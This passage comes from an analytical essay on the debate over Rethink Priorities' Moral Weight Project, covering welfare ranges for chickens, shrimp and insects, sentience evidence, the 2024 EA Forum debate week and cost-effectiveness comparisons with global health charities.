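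Other people would balk at the result itself, because they can't believe that a chicken feels pain as intensely as a human even if hedonism is true. Fischer replies that nobody has ever checked this intuition against an independent standard. Forecasters can learn to trust their judgment because they find out whether their forecasts came true, but nobody finds out how much a chicken's pain hurts. (Sempere said he would be surprised if his prior were uncalibrated, since he is familiar with forecasting. That experience comes from questions that eventually get an answer.)

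Fischer also gives reasons to expect the intuition to be biased:

- People confuse variety with intensity. Losing a friend isn't necessarily more intense at any given moment than breaking a leg.
- People can't imagine being a chicken, so they assume that its pain must be very different from theirs, and then that it must be weaker.
- People think less of animals they regard as food. In a 2011 experiment, Bratanova and colleagues told participants about a marsupial from Papua New Guinea. Those who heard that people hunt it for food judged it less able to suffer.

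These are good reasons to distrust a strong intuition that animals feel little. But nobody has checked the intuition that pain is similar across species either, and people can also read too much human feeling into animals. If we discard all the unchecked intuitions, we don't know how pain compares across species, and not knowing gives us no reason to expect near-equality.

Fischer tries to supply such a reason from evolution. If greater cognitive ability had made more intense feelings useful, we would expect the most intense human feelings to concern the things those abilities help us with, such as securing food for next year. Instead, the worst pains come from injury, hunger and thirst, as they do in other animals. Chickens might even need stronger pain than humans, because they can't reason about why they should avoid an injury next time.

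Fischer makes a similar point about the theory that pleasure and pain help animals choose between options. Humans may be able to hold only about four items in mind at once, so their welfare range may not be much larger than a chicken's. By the same reasoning, a shrimp that could compare just two options might have half the human range. But Fischer was writing about chickens, and nobody has tested whether the main species of farmed shrimp weighs options against each other at all.

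### Who has to justify a difference

Fischer's more basic defence is his policy of not assuming differences between species without justification, which he described in his reply to *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*. This policy puts the burden of proof on anyone who proposes a difference, and he said it depends on giving little weight to one's priors. He agreed that people should have low confidence in the results, but said they should also have low confidence in the alternatives.

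This policy requires deciding what to treat as equal. A commenter on Nick Laing's post argued that someone with no information would give every individual the same moral weight, and that by that standard even animal advocates are biased towards humans. Jeff Kaufman replied that a better starting point would be equal weight for every cell, or perhaps every atom or neuron. He noted that this would still be friendlier to animals than ordinary morality is.

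The commenter answered that individuals are conscious, whereas cells and neurons aren't. That is a reasonable ground for starting with individuals, but it already relies on knowledge about where experience happens. Kaufman's point shows that "no difference without a justification" can lead to very different results depending on the unit, though not that neurons are the right unit. Someone who starts with equal weight per neuron has to justify giving a shrimp more than a millionth of a human's range, while someone who starts with equal weight per individual has to justify giving it less than a human's full range.

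Vasco Grilo's curves, which raise the neuron ratio to some power, show how much this matters. A shrimp has about a millionth as many neurons as a human, which gives these welfare ranges:

| Power | Shrimp's range as a fraction of a human's | Shrimp needed to equal one human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal individuals) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.188 (fitted to the book's estimates) | 0.07 | 13 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 1,000 |
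| 1 (equal neurons) | 0.000001 | 1 million |
| 2 | 0.000000000001 | 1 trillion |

The book's figure of 0.08 is close to the second row. Grilo also estimated the cost-effectiveness of a campaign to stun farmed shrimp before slaughter, compared with the top charities of GiveWell, which evaluates charities that help people. By this estimate, the campaign was about 1,670 times as cost-effective with a power of 0.5 and about 0.00167 times with a power of 1.5.

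When a reader of the 2023 post asked why missing research lowers an animal's score, Fischer replied that he trusted neither of the alternatives, which were the team's priors and "some other arbitrary starting point", such as neuron counts. However, assuming equality between individuals is also a starting point.

The policy also needs a lower limit. In *Effects on microorganisms are much larger than those on animals and plants*, an EA Forum contributor argued that, on the project's assumptions, effects on microorganisms would be much larger than effects on humans and farmed animals. The contributor wondered whether Rethink Priorities had itself been reluctant to accept results that favoured nematodes, plants and microorganisms, and understood Fischer to think that the method doesn't apply to silkworms or to anything as simple or simpler. A limit is sensible, since a list of traits such as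 anxiety-like behaviour is of little use for assessing bacteria. But the 2023 estimates included silkworms, so Fischer seems to have moved the limit since.

### The evidence on farmed shrimp

Even someone who accepts everything Fischer says about intuitions can object that the evidence on shrimp is too thin. Rob Velzeboer made this case in 2026, concentrating on *Litopenaeus vannamei*, the shrimp species that farmers raise most.

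In 2021, a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, reviewed the evidence on crabs, lobsters and shrimp using eight criteria for sentience. The criteria include having pain receptors, having brain regions that integrate information, protecting an injured part of the body, and valuing pain relief. The team had high confidence that *L. vannamei* has pain receptors, medium confidence that anaesthetics affect its response to injury, and low confidence that it meets the other six criteria, in most cases because nobody had done the research.

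The evidence on anaesthetics comes from the farming practice of cutting off a shrimp's eyestalks to make it mature faster. The shrimp then swims erratically and flicks its tail. Lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, reduces this reaction, but Velzeboer points out that the drug may simply make the animal move less.

He also cites two findings that count against sentience. The brain regions linked to learning and memory in related animals look small and poorly developed in *L. vannamei*. And one kind of shrimp groomed its antenna after researchers applied an acid or an alkali, but *Litopenaeus setiferus*, a close relative of the farmed species, did not do so in a later study.

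Birch's team still recommended that UK law protect all these animals, partly because leaving out one group of shrimp would be confusing. In his 2024 book, however, Birch classes *L. vannamei*, along with worms and insect larvae, as a priority for further research rather than a candidate for sentience.

Fischer granted that the evidence for sentience in this species is thin, and said he didn't think scepticism unreasonable. But he disputed each of Velzeboer's points:

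- **Brain regions:** A small structure can still work well, and in a small animal it may just be efficient. The size of these regions may reflect how much the animal relies on smell, and other regions that integrate information don't look obviously reduced.
- **Grooming:** Studies of animal behaviour often find nothing. The researchers in this one used extremely strong chemicals because weaker ones had produced no response, and the animals may not have processed them normally. They also didn't count rubbing an antenna against the tank wall as grooming, as earlier researchers had. An animal in pain may withdraw or eat less instead.
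- **Anaesthetics:** They can suppress movement in general, but they are still a standard tool for telling a reflex from a response that the brain controls.
- **Related species:** Crabs, lobsters and shrimp probably share much of their nervous system and behaviour. If crabs feel pain, we should expect shrimp to do so unless there is a strong reason to think they lost the capacity.

The first two answers considerably weaken the evidence against sentience. Velzeboer's grooming result also depends on an inference from a related species, though one much closer to *L. vannamei* than a crab is. But Fischer's answers add no new evidence that *L. vannamei* feels anything, and most of the case for its sentience still comes from other animals.

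Fischer wrote in 2023 that there was no good argument for putting the probability of sentience below 1% for any of the invertebrates, and that scepticism about sentience would probably justify only fairly modest discounts. But the discount for shrimp could be large even within that limit. Replacing the book's 40% probability of sentience with 1% would cut the estimate for shrimp from 8% of a human's welfare range to 0.2%.

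### How badly insects can suffer

The evidence for sentience is stronger for adult insects than for farmed shrimp. When Birch and his colleagues applied the same eight criteria to insects, they had high or very high confidence that flies and mosquitoes meet six of them and that ants meet four. However, insects farmed for food and feed are often larvae, which Birch classes as a research priority, as he does the shrimp.

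These criteria also provide little evidence of how bad an insect's pain can be. Velzeboer cites a 1984 paper by Eisemann and colleagues, who described insects that put their full weight on crushed feet and a locust that kept feeding while a mantis ate it. A mammal in severe pain would usually stop eating. Velzeboer therefore thinks insects may feel only mild or local pain, if they feel any.

In a detailed reply to that paper, Fischer and the entomologist Meghan Barrett argue that the evidence is entirely anecdotal and that a systematic survey might find such behaviour unusual. Velzeboer himself notes evidence that cockroaches tend their wounds. Still, he is right to ask how bad an insect's worst pain is, because a welfare range depends on it. Researchers could learn more about this by measuring how much injured insects cut back on feeding and mating than by showing again that insects respond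 to harm.

In *Caring about Bugs Isn't Weird*, Fischer (2025) answers Habryka's charge that such concern is crazy by citing entomologists. He has spoken with hundreds of them, and most think it reasonable to care about insect welfare. Given the choice, most would rather kill insects in a way that doesn't distress them. Fischer admits that the entomologists who talk to a philosopher are partly self-selected. Even if they are typical, their attitude supports some concern for insects but not any particular welfare range. An entomologist could prefer a gentler killing method while thinking that a fly matters a millionth as much as a person.

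Fischer also regrets having implied in talks that the case for insects is "a wild gambit" that depends on their enormous numbers. He would give invertebrates at most about 10% of the money spent on animals in the near term, partly because the organisations working on them couldn't yet use more. He worries about getting "mugged", or letting a small chance of an enormous benefit override everything else. He also distrusts hastily built models whose results depend heavily on speculative inputs.

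Grilo replied that acting on a 1% chance of sentience doesn't count as being mugged, because 1% is too high. A British driver's risk of dying is about one in four million per 100 kilometres, yet people don't feel mugged when the government spends money on road safety. The comparison is imperfect because the road figure comes from counting deaths, while the 1% is a judgment. Grilo accepts that the 1% isn't robust, but he sees that as a reason to do more research on these animals rather than ignore them.

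## The 2024 debate week and the step from welfare ranges to moral weights

From 7 to 13 October 2024, the EA Forum held a debate on whether it would be better to spend an extra $100 million on animal welfare than on global health. Users voted under their own names by placing their picture on a slider from full disagreement (0) to full agreement (1), and could explain their vote in a comment. The 564 votes averaged 0.70. Nineteen people, including Jeff Kaufman, fully disagreed, and at least 92 voted in the bottom third of the slider.

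A position on the slider could express how sure a voter was or how large they thought the difference was, so an average of 0.70 doesn't mean that 70% of the voters agreed, or that they would have given animals 70% of the money. The voters also weren't a random sample of the movement. In a thread under *weeatquince's Quick takes*, one commenter guessed that animal advocates were overrepresented, partly because an online community for advocates sends people to the forum.

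Some votes had little to do with how much animals can feel. In Toby Tremlett's *Discussion thread* (2024), which collected the voters' comments, Abraham Rowe explained that he sided with animals only because the rules allowed the money to be spent over any period. He would have strongly disagreed with spending it within two years, because he doubted that animal groups were making good use of the roughly $200 million they already received. Assumptions about spending also affected the results of Rethink Priorities' own budgeting tool, which usually favoured animals but allocated nearly all the money to global health if returns there diminished more slowly.

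Still, much of the argument relied on the welfare ranges. Nick Laing counted 7 references to the Moral Weight Project in the first 15 posts of the week. He added that 80,000 Hours had used the figures as a key factor in ranking factory farming among the world's most pressing problems.

### How low the chicken estimate could go

In a popular comment, Aaron Bergman wrote that animal charities "robustly" beat global health charities, citing an analysis by Laura Duffy that used Rethink Priorities' ranges. Kaufman replied that the result isn't that robust, because someone could easily hold moral weights many orders of magnitude lower. For example, they might value one human more than a beehive. If a hive holds 50,000 bees, the project's median of 0.071 per bee makes it equal to about 3,500 people, so a bee would have to count about 3,500 times less than the project estimated for one person to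 outweigh the hive.

A user called CB asked how else anyone would come up with the weights. CB suspected that people pick a thousandth or a ten-thousandth because the project's result feels wrong and because they then don't have to change their behaviour. David Mathers, who had briefly worked on the project as a paid intern, thought bees were a poor test because they might not be conscious, while chickens and pigs are much more likely to be.

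The best-studied campaigns were for hens, so it matters more how far the chicken estimate could fall before the conclusion changed. The calculation in titotal's *Explaining the discrepancies in cost effectiveness ratings* (2024) makes it possible to work this out:

1. A 2019 report by Saulius Šimčikas implied that past campaigns moved about 42 hens out of cages per dollar. After a 40% discount for future campaigns, this leaves 25.2.
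2. Each move averts pain worth about 0.24 DALYs, before any adjustment for the hen being a hen.
3. Multiplying these gives about 6,014 "chicken DALYs" per $1,000.
4. Multiplying by the median range of 0.332 gives 1,996 human DALYs.

The Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, averts about 20 DALYs for the same money. titotal also did the calculation with neuron counts instead of the project's ranges, and for campaigns to improve the lives of broiler chickens, which are raised for meat.

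| Campaign | DALYs per $1,000 with the project's range | DALYs per $1,000 with neuron counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free hens | 1,996 | 17 |
| Better conditions for broilers | 246 | 2.2 |

Cage-free campaigns break even with bed nets when a chicken's range is 20 / 6,014, or about a three-hundredth of a human's. That is a hundredth of the project's median, but close to the figure from neuron counts. Cage-free campaigns could therefore still be more cost-effective if the chicken estimate were much too high, but not if the error were as large as Kaufman had in mind.

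Other inputs also matter a great deal. Three estimates made before the replication used the same welfare ranges but put cage-free campaigns at 1,500, 60 and 35 times as cost-effective as global health charities. The highest came from Vasco Grilo, who gave severe pain about ten times as much weight and didn't discount future campaigns. The figure of 60 came from Duffy's model, in which caged hens lay eggs for longer but no pain is added for the extra months. Derek Shiller of Rethink Priorities replied that this omission made the estimate more conservative, though he couldn't say whether it was deliberate. titotal could not explain the figure of 35.

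Emre Kaplan, who works on animal welfare, pointed out in the voters' thread that a welfare range doesn't measure how much a hen gains by leaving a cage. That depends on step 2, where the model converts the hours a hen spends in each grade of pain to DALYs. It counts a year of "disabling" pain as 2 to 10 DALYs, and this grade accounts for 80% of the benefit. Using 2 or 10 instead of the midpoint would change the benefit per hen from 0.24 to about 0.11 or 0.37.

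The conversion also fits badly with the symmetrical scale in Fischer's 2023 example. On that scale, the worst possible year is only one DALY below neutral, so no year of pain could amount to ten DALYs.

### Laing's four critical junctures

For the debate week, Laing wrote *Is RP’s Moral Weights Project too animal friendly?*, which argues that the project took the animal-friendly option at four points. The researchers were mostly sympathetic to animals, they assumed hedonism, they gave neuron counts little weight, and they didn't discount an animal's traits for being weaker than a human's. He didn't estimate the effect of the researchers' sympathies. He thought assuming hedonism had raised the estimates by a factor of 1.5 to 10, giving neuron counts little weight by 1.5 to 5, and not discounting weaker traits by 2 to 10, though the last range was a guess.

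Multiplying the lowest figures gives 4.5 and multiplying the highest gives 500, which is roughly Laing's range of 5 to 500. An earlier version had a range of 10 to 1,000, with a factor of up to 100 for neuron counts alone. The top of the current range is probably too high even by his own reasoning. He says in a footnote that giving neurons a lot of weight would make the discount for weaker traits largely unnecessary, but he reaches 500 by applying both in full.

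Laing acknowledged his interest as head of a human welfare organisation. He placed himself on the "human biased side" of the movement, though he thought he was more animal-friendly than 99% of the general population. He also stressed he wasn't arguing that any of the four decisions was wrong.

Grilo checked whether discounts of this size would change where the money should go. Multiplying together the multipliers from the earlier version gives a total discount of between 15 and 10,000 times, and he used the geometric mean of those two figures, about 387. He had estimated that chicken campaigns were 1,510 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities, and dividing by 387 leaves them 3.9 times as cost-effective. After the same discount, a campaign to stun shrimp before slaughter was 112 times as cost-effective as those charities.

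But his starting figure was about 15 times titotal's. The table applies various discounts to both.

| Discount | Chicken campaigns, from Grilo's 1,510 | Cage-free campaigns, from titotal's 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,510 | 100 |
| 5 (Laing's lowest) | 302 | 20 |
| 50 (geometric mean of 5 and 500) | 30 | 2 |
| 387 (Grilo's) | 3.9 | 0.26 |
| 500 (Laing's highest) | 3 | 0.2 |

With titotal's figure, Grilo's discount makes cage-free campaigns about a quarter as cost-effective as bed nets. With a discount in the middle of Laing's current range, the campaigns are still twice as cost-effective as bed nets, but that difference is smaller than the uncertainty about how to convert pain into DALYs.

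### Whether the researchers' sympathies matter

Fischer replied to Laing that the decisions should be judged by whether they were wrong, not by whom they favour. He said that critics who think neuron counts deserve more weight should explain why and how much. In his view, the post gave no reason to doubt the project's main finding, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than a human's. He said that doubting it would require a reason to think that neuron counts track intensity, a principled way to discount traits, or a reason to think that a different team would have reached a very different answer.

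Fischer is right that a list of animal-friendly choices doesn't show a mistake, especially since Laing's four junctures don't include choices that went the other way. But nobody can check a welfare range against a measurement, and many of the project's decisions had no clearly correct answer, so who made them is some evidence of how far off the results might be. Similarly, pollsters who all support one party can each make defensible adjustments and still produce a biased forecast.

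Laing said he could find nobody on the team who had publicly doubted that animals have high moral weight, and that he would have liked it to include one or two sceptics. He quoted Fischer's admission that he is "not above motivated reasoning", having worked on animal issues for much of the previous 12 years. Fischer had added that he often criticises pro-animal arguments, which is some reassurance about him but not about the team as a whole.

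His request for a reason to think another team would disagree is also hard to meet, because no other team has tried. Hardly anyone outside Rethink Priorities seems to have studied whether more neurons make experiences more intense. Mathers, who has a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness, said he knew of no philosopher or scientist who held that view. He later cautioned that he hadn't searched properly, and added that he knew of nobody outside Rethink Priorities who explicitly rejected it either.

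### What happens without hedonism

Fischer could use the project's numbers to answer Laing's second juncture, the assumption of hedonism. The cut of about two thirds assumed an objective list theory, which holds that things such as knowledge and friendship are good in themselves for people. To be cautious, the project also considered a tenfold cut, and doubted that even this would matter in practice.

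Laing argued that modelers should include every factor, even those that seem too small to matter, and ask only at the end which ones made a difference. He is right, because three separate factors of three can each look unimportant but multiply to 27.

The size of the factor depends on how much of human welfare consists of pleasure and pain. Suppose they make up a share *h* of the human range, and that a chicken has none of the other goods. The chicken's range is then *h* × 0.332. A share of a third gives 0.11 and a share of a tenth gives 0.033. The range would fall to the break-even point of 0.0033 only if pleasure and pain made up 1% of what can go well or badly for a person. That is hard to believe, since severe pain can ruin a life that has every other good.

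In 2023, Joel Tan had already objected to the assumption of hedonism. Fischer answered that many animal campaigns would remain competitive even if humans had a hundredfold advantage. If he meant that a chicken's welfare range is a hundredth of a human's, titotal's figures support his claim for hens. Cage-free campaigns would avert about 60 DALYs per $1,000, three times as many as bed nets, though broiler campaigns would avert only about 7. If he meant dividing the project's estimate by a hundred, cage-free campaigns would only match bed nets.

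However, bed nets mostly save lives, while cage-free campaigns mostly reduce pain. A non-hedonist may think that a child who dies of malaria loses a lifetime of friendships, achievements and plans, and that a DALY gained by saving a life is therefore worth much more than a DALY of pain relief. The two theories could then differ more on this comparison than on one between a hen's pain and a person's pain.

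Another commenter on Laing's post objected to hedonism because it would approve of replacing humanity with a species that had 7% more welfare. Michael St. Jules replied that almost any view that adds up welfare has this problem, including views on which welfare consists of satisfied preferences. He prefers views on which it is good to satisfy existing preferences but not to create new ones just to satisfy them. The objection is therefore mainly to another of the project's assumptions, that we should maximise total welfare.

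### Why a welfare range is not yet a moral weight

Fischer told Laing that anyone who rejects the project's ethical assumptions "definitely shouldn’t" use its numbers as moral weights. He said people who think pleasure and pain are only one part of welfare should treat the numbers as a baseline and adjust them. In 2025 he called the project "badly named" because it estimates how intense feelings can be, not how much a benefit to an animal matters all things considered.

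Fischer had illustrated the difference in reply to a reader worried about how much a human life counted in these comparisons. He wrote that he would save the reader rather than a hundred chickens, and his own children rather than a hundred strangers. But he didn't think his children could have more welfare than the strangers, or that the reader could have a hundred times as much as a chicken. He also said he was unsure about all four of the project's main assumptions: utilitarianism, hedonism, unitarianism, and the view that equally intense pleasures and pains matter equally.

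But the name was deliberate, since *Moral weights for animals*, a set of notes on the project's introduction, records the project's objective as providing "moral weights" for 11 farmed species. The project had also argued that people who reject its assumptions can't just ignore the results. That claim is compatible with Fischer's later one, because almost everyone thinks pain matters to some extent and so needs some estimate of how much pain there is. Even so, when a project sets out to provide moral weights, donors can be expected to use its figures that way.

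Rethink Priorities' own tools show that a funding decision depends on much more than welfare ranges. During the debate week, the organisation described a "moral parliament" in which different ethical views jointly divide a budget. With every view equally represented, a rule that maximises expected value gave nearly all the money to shrimp campaigns, because the views that favour them do so very strongly. When the same views each voted for the budgets they approved of, the winning budget leaned towards global health.

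### Calls for a second project, and the Cross-Cause Fund

In June 2025, Laing started another forum debate, *Someone should commission new moral weights work in the next year*. He wanted a new team to start more or less from scratch, because so much depended on one piece of research. One commenter warned that a single highly cited study can become a "gravity well" for a whole field. Laing also found it strange that Rethink Priorities didn't seem to have changed its numbers or methods after criticism. This was unfair, because the book had already changed both.

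Fischer welcomed the idea of others working on the problem, including people whose approach is unfriendly to animals. But he preferred a consortium to separate teams, because a full answer has to deal with theories of welfare, gaps in the data and ethical disagreements, which is too much for a small group. Laing replied that new researchers might find it hard to develop their own methods if Rethink Priorities were involved from the start, and that collaboration could come later.

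A consortium would probably produce a better single estimate, but it wouldn't show how much the answer depends on who does the work. St. Jules suggested a smaller project, in which a few people could concentrate on the main points of dispute and build their own models, mostly using data Rethink Priorities had already collected. This seems the best place to start, since critics have disputed the scoring and weighting much more than the literature review.

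Fischer said that there had been few updates apart from the book because funding "is, and long has been, the bottleneck". In 2021, Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, had given Rethink Priorities $315,500 for moral weight research. With more money, Fischer's team would like to combine its animal data using a Bayesian method it developed to assess consciousness in AI systems.

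In May 2026, Rethink Priorities began using its research to allocate donations itself, through a Cross-Cause Fund that divides them among global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes. The announcement lists the Moral Weight Project among the work underlying the fund and, despite Fischer's remark a year earlier, describes the project as a framework for "human-animal moral weight conversions". The fund distributed more than $700,000 in its first round, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cross-Cause Fund our first distribution round*.

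The fund does take more of the steps between a welfare range and a decision. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* explains that its model includes several ethical worldviews, each with its own moral weights and attitude to risk, and uses six methods to combine them. The model also separates the probability that an animal matters at all from how much it matters if it does, which the 2023 estimates had multiplied together. A cautious donor might treat a chicken with a 50% chance of feeling pain differently from one that certainly feels half as much as a human, because only helping the first is a gamble.

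Laing repeated his concern about bias in the comments on *Announcing the Rethink Priorities Cross-Cause Fund*. He wrote that half of the researchers he looked at had been strong advocates for animals and that none seemed to have a special interest in global health. He thought this mattered more now that donations were involved. Marcus Davis, who runs Rethink Priorities, answered that those researchers weren't the main contributors and that the project's leader had started out in global health. He agreed that no organisation in the movement is unbiased, but said his team published its assumptions for that reason, and he asked Laing to name specific inputs that were wrong.

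Laing compared the situation to economics, where Joseph Stiglitz and Milton Friedman both did high-quality work but often reached almost opposite conclusions. Davis liked the analogy and wished other groups would build similar models that people could compare with his team's. Laing replied that there were no other groups, so Rethink Priorities was more like Aristotle dominating philosophy and had a greater responsibility to balance its own team.
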